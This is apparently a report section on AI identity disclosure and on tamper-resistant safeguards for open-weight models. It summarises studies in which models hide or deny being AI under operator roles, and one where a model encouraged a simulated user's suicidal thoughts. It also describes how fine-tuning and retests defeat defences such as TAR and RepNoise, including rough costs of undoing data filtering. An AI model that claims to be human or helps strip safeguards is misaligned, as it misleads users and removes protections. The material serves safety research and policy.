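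Diep asked the models how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned and what their limits were, but never asked outright whether they were AIs. A low score therefore often means that a model left something out, and doesn't show that it would have lied if asked directly. The models' average scores under professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% and were only weakly related to the number of weights.

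In a separate experiment, Diep tried to restore disclosure while keeping the neurosurgeon role. Telling the models to prioritise honesty raised the disclosure rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling them to answer honestly if asked about their "true nature" raised it to 66.6%. The effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of almost 90 in another, so an operator who adds such an instruction still needs to test it on the model in use.

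Two studies by researchers at AISI did ask models directly whether they were AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) put 20 versions of the question to six text models, four of them from developers that publish weights. *RealityTest* (2026) first asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would write or say to find out whether they were talking to a machine. It then put the direct questions among their answers to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each in a role such as a bank's customer service agent.

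| Share of answers disclosing that the model is an AI | No human role | Assigned role | Told to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep, sixteen models, indirect questions | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Nearly 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Below 1.5% for all |
| *RealityTest*, three best text and three best speech models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

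In *RealityTest*, text models assigned a role disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Rates differed greatly even between models from the same company, with GPT-4o at 13% and GPT-5.1 at 86%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so a supplier that tests with three stock questions may get a misleadingly good or bad result.

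Gausen and colleagues also took system prompts that forbade disclosure and added a line requiring it, but disclosure stayed below 25%. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight flagship models and found that all of them hid being an AI when the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction when the task rewarded it. An operator who wants a chatbot to pass as a person therefore has little reason to modify its weights.

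### Models that name the wrong maker

A model may say that it is an AI but misidentify which one. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gave an early classification of such errors, including mistakes about which company made the model. The largest survey among these sources, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *who do llms self identify as*, put short questions such as "Who are you?" to 190 models in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 8% of the answers gave a wrong name. Around 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, so a minority of models account for most of the errors.

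Some of these models consistently give the same wrong name. When three versions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, misnamed themselves, they claimed to be Claude between about 95% and 100% of the time. A common explanation is distillation, in this case training a model on the answers of a competitor's model, which often contain the competitor's name. But a wrong name doesn't prove distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 also misnamed itself, though only in Chinese. Published text now contains many conversations with well-known chatbots, and a model could pick up a name from those. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) adds that a model may make a name up. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questions, found that models mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which is consistent with both distillation and learning names from published text.

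The survey also found that some hosting companies insert a hidden system prompt, which can give a model a name or hide a wrong one. Of 238 models available through one marketplace, only 180 had at least one host that added no text. A company that tries a model on a host that inserts a prompt, then downloads the weights, may find that its own copy gives a different name.

None of this necessarily breaches a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A Kimi model that introduces itself as Claude has still told the user that it is a machine. The error matters more when someone wants to report a fault, because the complaint may go to the wrong company. Downstream modifiers who fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers may introduce the same error, since the model may learn the stronger model's name along with its skills.

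### Disclosure before and after fine-tuning

There is little direct evidence on how fine-tuning affects this disclosure. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, and then asked each resulting model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most no longer reliably named themselves or their maker, and gave many different accounts of themselves. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, though its answers also became unstable when the researchers asked for a particular format.

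Tagade and colleagues counted an answer from Qwen as accurate if it contained "Qwen" or "Alibaba", so their test doesn't settle whether these models would still say they are AI. The answer "I'm an AI assistant" would fail, although it gives users what disclosure laws require, and so would a claim to be a nurse called Maria. The training data was also deliberately bad, so the results may not carry over to a company that fine-tunes on good legal or medical examples.

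Fine-tuning does not always stop a model from saying it is an AI. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model that, when greeted with "Hello, how are you?", called itself a large language model both before and after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning impaired some more useful abilities, making the model stop jokes before the punchline and cut short about one story in three. A few sample answers can't establish how often self-identification survives.

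Training on harmless-looking data does not guarantee that a model will still say it is an AI either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that ordinary-looking examples can change a model's persona in ways that researchers who read the examples seldom foresee.

Changing a model's activations while it runs can also make it stop identifying as an AI. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models professional roles in which they normally still said they were AIs. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the pattern typical of an assistant, all three models took on other identities more often. Qwen 3 32B, in the role of an economist, said before the shift that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, and afterwards that it was born in São Paulo.

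For quantization, pruning and merging, even evidence of this limited kind appears to be missing.

### Limits, warnings and help in a crisis

Specialist training can change how a model conveys its limits. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The models' average risk scores were nearly the same, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a 0-to-5 scale. But two of the medical models, whose developers had continued pretraining on biomedical text, gave less of some kinds of risky advice and sounded more overconfident. The third, Med42, was trained on clinical instructions and gave less risky dosing advice without the added overconfidence. A buyer who saw only the average would miss this difference and have no reason to add a notice about the model's limits.

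Warnings can disappear even when no one downstream modifies the model. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. With so few warnings left in the original models, testing whether fine-tuning removes them would reveal little. A service that needs a warning on every medical answer should add it in its own software.

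There is less evidence on how models treat people in crisis. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B talk with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, its activations drifted away from the assistant pattern and it came to encourage the user's suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within their normal range mitigated this. One conversation is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Because the model was unmodified, anyone who tests a fine-tuned copy for this behaviour also needs to run the same long conversations on the original, or they may blame the fine-tuning for a fault that was already there.

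### What the refusal results do and do not suggest

Late in training, models learn both to refuse requests and to say that they are AIs. Fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, so assuming that disclosure is sturdier would be unwise. But the refusal figures can't replace the missing measurements of disclosure in modified models.

Training that rewards answering may weaken refusals, but it may not weaken disclosure in the same way, because a model that admits to being an AI is still answering. The content of the training examples probably matters more. If a company trains a support chatbot on transcripts of its human staff, who give their own names and mention their lunch breaks, the model may learn to do the same. Training on legal documents would not teach it this. Hossain and colleagues also searched for the worst case, and there is no comparable search for disclosure.

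Disclosure is also easier to restore than refusals. A company that accidentally weakens its model's refusals has to retrain the model or build filters around it. If the company weakens disclosure, a line in the system prompt can partly restore it, and the company can put a notice on the screen. But a dishonest operator can also use the system prompt to tell the model not to disclose that it is an AI. Making disclosure hard to train away would therefore achieve little by itself, and a rule should also specify which operator instructions the model must not follow.

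### Spoken disclosure and a fixed notice

Gausen and colleagues argue that the model itself should disclose that it is an AI. An operator can leave a label out of an app, a phone call has no screen to show one, and people stop noticing labels they see every day. A model that answers truthfully lets users check whenever they are in doubt, without interrupting role-play they have chosen. The researchers also call this the only mechanism that operators "cannot unilaterally" remove, which is closer to a goal than a description of current models. In their own experiment, a single instruction removed disclosure. They did not test changes to the weights, which the operator of an open-weight model can also make.

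Spoken disclosure also depends on the user asking. In *RealityTest*, people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI in only 31% of their responses, and direct questions were least common in scenarios involving deception, such as scams and dating. Models were also less likely to disclose in those scenarios than in customer service.

A notice fixed in the interface, such as a line above the chat window or a recorded sentence at the start of a call, reaches people who would never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Because the notice sits outside the model, it survives fine-tuning, merging and a switch to another model. But it depends entirely on the operator, and a fraudster will leave it out. Separate software that answers questions about identity also keeps working when the weights change, but it may miss some questions, since those that people wrote for *RealityTest*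 were far more varied than those a language model generated.

A regulator can check a notice by opening the app or calling the number. To check whether the model itself says it is an AI, the regulator has to ask it in many different wordings, using the copy the company runs with the company's system prompt in place.

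## Training safeguards to resist removal

Fine-tuning weakens refusals easily, partly because ordinary safety training does nothing to prepare a model for further training. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods that do, mostly to protect refusals or to keep dangerous knowledge suppressed. Some make tampering slower or less reliable. But outside testers have repeatedly undone these defences with much less effort than the developers reported, and the most resistant models have lost much of their general ability.

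### Making harmful training backfire

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program measures the model's errors on a few examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect those errors. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. A developer can't control these steps after releasing the model, but can choose the weights they start from.

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues used this idea to build models they called self-destructing. During development, they simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for a harmful task, then adjusted the starting weights to keep the attacker's errors as high as possible. They worked with small models that analyse text but don't write it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried the same objective on a chat model in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The attacker's errors rose sharply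 in the first few steps but soon fell, so anyone who kept training would have got past the defence.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a later method, SEAM, that tries to make harmful training ruin the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful answers and *g*ᵤ the gradient for useful ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between them:

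cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵤ) = (*g*ₕ · *g*ᵤ) / (|*g*ₕ| |*g*ᵤ|)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The closer it is to −1, the more each training step towards harmful answers also moves the model away from useful ones. If this works, the attacker ends up with a model that no longer refuses but can't do much either. However, SEAM sets up this relationship at the weights the developer releases, and it may weaken as the attacker's training changes them.

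### Scrambling the activations behind a harmful answer

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets the model's activations. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model, runs harmful text through both versions, and trains the new version until its activations on that text point in a direction unrelated to the original's. On harmless text, the activations have to stay the same. If the model starts to write a harmful answer, its output should become incoherent, because the internal calculations that would have produced the answer no longer work.

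Several other defences are variations on this approach. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer of the model. CRL extends circuit breaking by training the model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless text well apart.

In latent adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for a small change to the model's activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. Fine-tuning also alters activations, so a model trained this way might keep refusing for longer when it is fine-tuned. But the method prepares the model only indirectly, because the developer never simulates fine-tuning itself.

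Circuit breaking resists prompts much better than it resists training. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model kept almost all of its conversational ability, scoring 8.0 out of 10 compared with 8.1 before. After they fine-tuned the model in five harmful ways, prompts designed to get past refusals worked 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning.

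### How TAR rehearses an attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, prepares a model more directly for fine-tuning. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't itself have to resist removal. In the main experiments, this safeguard was training that scrambled the model's activations on text about a dangerous subject. The developer then repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how much harm the tampered version could do, and changes the weights from before the simulated attack to reduce that harm. The same update corrects for any loss of ordinary ability. The main experiments repeated this cycle 750 times, with 64 steps of fine-tuning each time.

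In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of *H*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers the attacks the developer simulates. *H* measures the harm left after an attack, and *R* measures the loss of ordinary ability. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology.

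*R* has two parts. One is the model's error in predicting the next word of harmless text. The other is the squared distance between its activations on that text and its activations on the same text before the second stage. This part discourages the model from changing how it handles ordinary subjects.

*H* depends on what the developer wants to protect. For dangerous knowledge, *H* is lowest when the tampered model is as uncertain as possible about the next word. Tamirisa and colleagues found that with this choice the simulated attacker failed throughout all 64 steps, which solved the problem they had seen with the self-destructing objective. For refusals, *H* is low when the tampered model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

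TAR also takes a shortcut by treating the attacker's changes as fixed and applying the correction calculated for the tampered model to the original. An exact calculation would require the developer to trace the effect of a change in the original weights through all 64 further steps, which may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting defence depends heavily on which attacks the developer rehearsed.

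### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for expertise useful in building weapons or attacking computers. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The team ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, % of answers correct | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
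|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Dangerous subject, TAR before tampering | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Dangerous subject, TAR after tampering (average) | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other subjects, TAR before tampering | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

After the attacks, the TAR models' scores on the dangerous subjects were still, on average, close to those expected from guessing. A model treated with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, began almost as low in biology, at 31.2%, but rose to 64.9% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

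The average for biology hides some clear failures. In six of the 26 attacks, the model's score rose above 50%, and the highest was 68%, almost the same as with no defence. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was inconsistent in resisting LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods that take little compute. They showed that a developer could patch particular weaknesses, and expected future work to deal with the rest.

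The version of TAR for refusals had a much smaller effect. After tampering, prompts designed to get past refusals worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. The TAR model's conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, while the ordinary model's was 8.1.

### Why early results looked better than they were

Casper and colleagues report that papers introducing a defence often claim it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best defence lasted several hundred training steps and ordinary safety training lasted only dozens. Part of this gap may come from counting examples rather than steps. A step usually processes a batch of examples, and at 32 per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps. But the first version of the TAR paper, from 2024, counted in steps and claimed resistance to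 5,000 of them, while the published version claims hundreds.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR and RepNoise in detail. RepNoise's developers had reported that a model protected by it still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested the models that both teams had released, mostly using the kinds of attack each defence was meant to withstand.

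Qi and colleagues found that luck had affected the original results. The code used to test RepNoise presented the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating a test would give the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. For three attacks on TAR, the developers had reported two complete failures and one partial success. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60% on the biology questions, close to the model's score before TAR.

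A defence that usually works can still fail within a few attempts. If an attack succeeds three times in ten, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Small technical choices also affected how well the safeguards held. The attacks worked more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used standard one. TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps and damaging the model. When training stayed stable, most of the suppressed knowledge came back.

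The question format made the first version of TAR look more thorough than it was. It scored about 25% on the biology test in the usual format, which checks only which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat and read its full replies, it scored above 45%. The developers' second version fixed this, but it was overcautious about harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

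Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR paper summarised its results. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on one approach using the same training text. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence. Averaging over all 28 gave little weight to the attack that worked best, although a real attacker would choose that one.

Qi and colleagues' most important finding is that these methods can leave knowledge in a model that appears to have lost it. They reasoned that training on unrelated text couldn't bring back knowledge that was gone, yet harmless training restored much of the TAR model's score on the biology test. As few as 100 harmless examples also largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Developers often describe these methods as "unlearning", which suggests that the knowledge has been removed. A developer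 who makes that claim to a regulator should therefore have to show more than a low test score.

### Hardened models in TamperBench

The retests covered two defences, TAR and RepNoise. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test many more with the same attacks and the same search for the most damaging settings. They began with five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. These used circuit breaking, CRL, latent adversarial training, TAR and ReFAT, which trains the model while simulating the removal of refusals.

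Only CRL and TAR improved on the undefended model, and neither by much. CRL helped against accidental damage, reducing the average StrongREJECT score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under malicious tampering its average score was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the general exam questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This left the TAR model closer to guessing than to its original performance. Few users would choose a model that loses this much accuracy for a comparatively small drop in its StrongREJECT score.

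A released model might do badly because its developers trained it poorly, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. None of the 21 hardened models withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. Four of the defences, including CRL, changed the average StrongREJECT score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models for which they report this comparison. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average StrongREJECT score was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

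Results were better against a weaker attack. Some of these defences were designed for training data with only a small share of harmful examples, so Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. They also searched for better settings for two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR.

| StrongREJECT score after the weaker attack | Original settings | Tuned settings |
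|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six combinations of model and defence. With tuned settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exam score by 8 percentage points instead of 14. This attack roughly represents a company fine-tuning a model on customer messages, a few of which happen to be harmful, so a well-tuned defence might help such a company. Against the full-strength version of the attack, every combination still scored at least 0.82.

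### Whether training can be slowed for an attacker

These experiments can't rule out a better defence. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat defences more generally, as ways of slowing training, and work out how much delay a developer could build into the weights.

One defense against removal increases a model's curvature, which is how quickly the slope of its error changes as its weights change. In a model with a single weight *w* and error ½*Lw*², the best value of *w* is zero and *L* is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η replaces *w* with (1 − η*L*)*w*. If η*L* is greater than 2, each step moves *w* further from zero, and training fails. A developer who makes *L* 10,000 times larger therefore forces an attacker to use a learning rate 10,000 times smaller. If *L* is large enough, the changes to the weights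 become so small that rounding erases them.

Even with the best standard method and favourable assumptions, the number of steps needed to guarantee a good result grows with *L*:

*k* ≥ √(2*Ld*² / ε) − 1

Here *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Making *L* 10,000 times larger multiplies the number of steps required by about 100.

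Rosati and colleagues use this in a defence called SpecDef. Each layer of a model stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. In a few chosen layers, SpecDef multiplies the largest of these amounts by a large number α, then adds a layer after each of them to cancel the effect. The model gives practically the same answers, but its curvature is much higher. The developer has to do this only once, and it took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

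SpecDef stopped ordinary fine-tuning completely. Rosati and colleagues started with a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to suppress biology knowledge, and tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning at five learning rates. With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, training collapsed within about ten steps every time, and the model scored no better than guessing. All ten earlier defences they tested failed when they varied the learning rate. At four of the five rates, a model with TAR reached 60% on the biology questions after an average of 66 to 126 steps. Undefended Llama needed 10 to 30 steps, though it started from a higher score.

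The method has a serious drawback for an open release because it also blocks harmless training. A university couldn't adapt a locked model to a minority language, just as an attacker couldn't train it to help build weapons. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions will block training only on particular subjects.

They also prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the largest stretching amount to *M*, an attacker who makes the model *k* times larger can reduce it to the *k*th root of *M*. When *M* is a million, doubling the size brings it down to 1,000 and tripling brings it down to 100. If training works normally up to some amount *t*, the attacker needs

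*k* = log *M* / log *t*

A developer who squares *M* therefore only doubles the size that the attacker needs. Under standard assumptions about how the network is built, the proof covers any defence that uses the weights to slow training, but not other defences, such as leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer, which roughly doubled the model's size. With α at 100,000, restoring normal training required a model about four times larger again, and at 10 million it required one about ten times larger. Memory use then rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which one good consumer graphics card could handle. A similar increase would give gpt-oss-120b more than a trillion weights, which far fewer people could train, but nobody has shown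 that the same multiple applies at that size. The developer's honest users would also have to run the enlarged model.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and deter attackers with few resources, but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. For stronger guarantees they suggest looking at cryptography and at hardware that checks what software it is running. With either approach, users would no longer receive a file of weights they can run anywhere.

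A technical lock might still have legal uses. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues on the same approach, compares it with digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and software. Breaking those locks is illegal in many countries, even though skilled users can often do it. A similar law for AI models could make deliberate removal of a safeguard easier to punish and harder to pass off as an accident, but it would not help when nobody can identify who removed the safeguard.

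*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out that even if a model's weights could not be changed, someone could use it to train a new model and then modify that one freely. The paper proposes scrambling how the original ranks possible next words, so that a copy learns less from those rankings while the original stays useful. Copies trained from a scrambled model did worse than models trained with a simple technique that does not use another model.

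### Work from 2026

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and Kuo and colleagues both found that defences built against fine-tuning also fail against changes that need no training. Kuo and colleagues propose adding one of these changes to the attacks that a developer simulates, as TAR does with fine-tuning. Adding this to existing defences reduced the success of such attacks by 10% to 20%, but many still worked.

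*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks a model faces during safety training. This addresses a plausible weakness of TAR, whose simulated attackers stopped after 64 steps, while real ones can continue for as long as they like. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies the same weakness by examining why defences erode as malicious training continues. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, presents another way to lock released weights, for cases where the risk of unauthorised changes outweighs the benefits of letting users adapt a model.

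Independent retests will matter as much as new methods, given what happened to TAR and RepNoise. Until another group has tried to break a defence, a regulator should treat the number of training steps its developers say it withstands as a best-case estimate.

### What a partial barrier is worth

Defenders of this research argue that a safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues set out to stop only attackers with limited computing power, because someone who can afford a large fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch could build one without safeguards anyway. They also argue that releasing a model that anyone can easily turn to dangerous uses might breach developers' duty under tort law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A defence that makes misuse harder could count as such a precaution, provided it doesn't ruin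 the model.

It is less certain whether the extra cost is high enough to matter. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a greater obstacle. A forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that attackers may soon get help from AI with the engineering. Skill would then matter less, and the main remaining barrier would be the price of computing.

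Partial protection is easier to justify when nobody is trying to remove the safeguard. Qi and colleagues see protection against accidental damage as real progress, as long as developers don't present it as protection against attackers. CRL's improvement after harmless fine-tuning is a modest example, and it came without the large loss of ability that TAR caused.

Qi and colleagues suggest basing honest claims about safeguards on the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so the buyer can decide whether that is enough. A comparable rating for an AI model would specify the kinds of modification it covers, the number of training steps and repeated attempts, the worst result, and how much the defence reduces the model's ability. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B could support a narrow rating for 64 steps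 of fine-tuning on data with 2% harmful examples. A developer could not honestly extend that rating to fine-tuning on harmful examples alone.

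## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns the material and fine-tuning cannot uncover it. Defences such as TAR and RepNoise instead try to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned. Anyone who wants a filtered model to have the knowledge must find suitable text and train the model on it. Filtering has held up against fine-tuning far better than defences that developers add after training, although the computing needed to undo it in published experiments costs less than $100.

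### The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most detailed public test of the idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens, and varied what the filter let through. The dangerous knowledge they studied was biology that might help someone build a weapon. As a proxy for that knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP, the question set on which Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR.

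The first stage of the filter is a word search. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous material. Filtering, including building the term list and training the classifier, added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model.

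A developer can also skip the classifier and discard everything the word search flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this throughout the training of one model. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, about 34.5 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more scientific text. For another model, they used the word search alone in the main stage and both the word search and the classifier in the final stage, where they removed 4.96% of documents.

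Much of the discarded text was harmless. On a labelled sample, the word search caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A developer who relies on the word search is probably discarding more harmless documents than dangerous ones, which might matter a good deal to someone building a model for biologists. In a more lenient version, O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely dangerous than not, and the share of data removed in the main stage fell to 0.94%.

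### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also used a second test in which the model sees the question without the options, and its answer is whichever of the four it gives the highest probability as a reply.

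| % of answers correct | No filter | Word search throughout | Word search, then both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but 9 or 10 points better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, so they either kept some of the knowledge or used clues in the options. General ability barely changed. The apparent gain in the last column is no reason to expect filtering to improve a model, because it comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the final word of a passage.

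The unfiltered model had limited knowledge too, so filtering had less to prevent than it would in a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the public version of the biology test, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size.

Before any tampering, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden. A regulator who tested only the released versions would have had little reason to prefer one method over the other.

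### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the dangerous subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with defences added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of training needed to restore what the filter had removed. This is compatible with the first description, but it makes clear that the protection runs out, whereas "resists 10,000 steps" sounds like a guarantee.

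Harmless fine-tuning is arguably the more informative test, because Qi and colleagues used it to show that TAR left knowledge in the model. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless those documents cover the subject.

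Filtering was the best defense against every kind of tampering except interference with the models' activations. This interference raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, though not their scores when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than any biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

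Besides filtering out dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, but this did not help. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### The price of undoing the filter

A common rule estimates the arithmetic operations needed to train a model as six times its number of weights times the number of tokens. For 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, that gives

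6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100 processor can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the fine-tuning takes a little under nine hours. At $4 an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues use for an H100, it costs about $35.

The experiment supports this estimate. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two newer H200 processors for four fine-tuning runs, two of which used LoRA, a method that needs less computation. Maiwald and colleagues calculate from this that one run on the full weights takes close to 10 processor-hours and costs about $50.

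The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack, so it took proportionally more computing. O'Brien and colleagues put it at 15,632 processor-hours, or roughly $63,000 at about $4 an hour. Filtering does not force an attacker to repeat much of that work. The number of steps in an attack is also a poor measure of its difficulty because, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, someone equipped to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more.

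The calculation leaves out the cost of the data. The attackers already had 24,453 relevant papers that other researchers had collected. Building the WMDP collections and tests, which also cover chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data for a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. They also suggest that truly hazardous material could be harder to collect than the stand-in they used, but add that nobody knows how good the data has to be. The calculation also leaves out skill, since some people who might misuse a model cannot fine-tune one.

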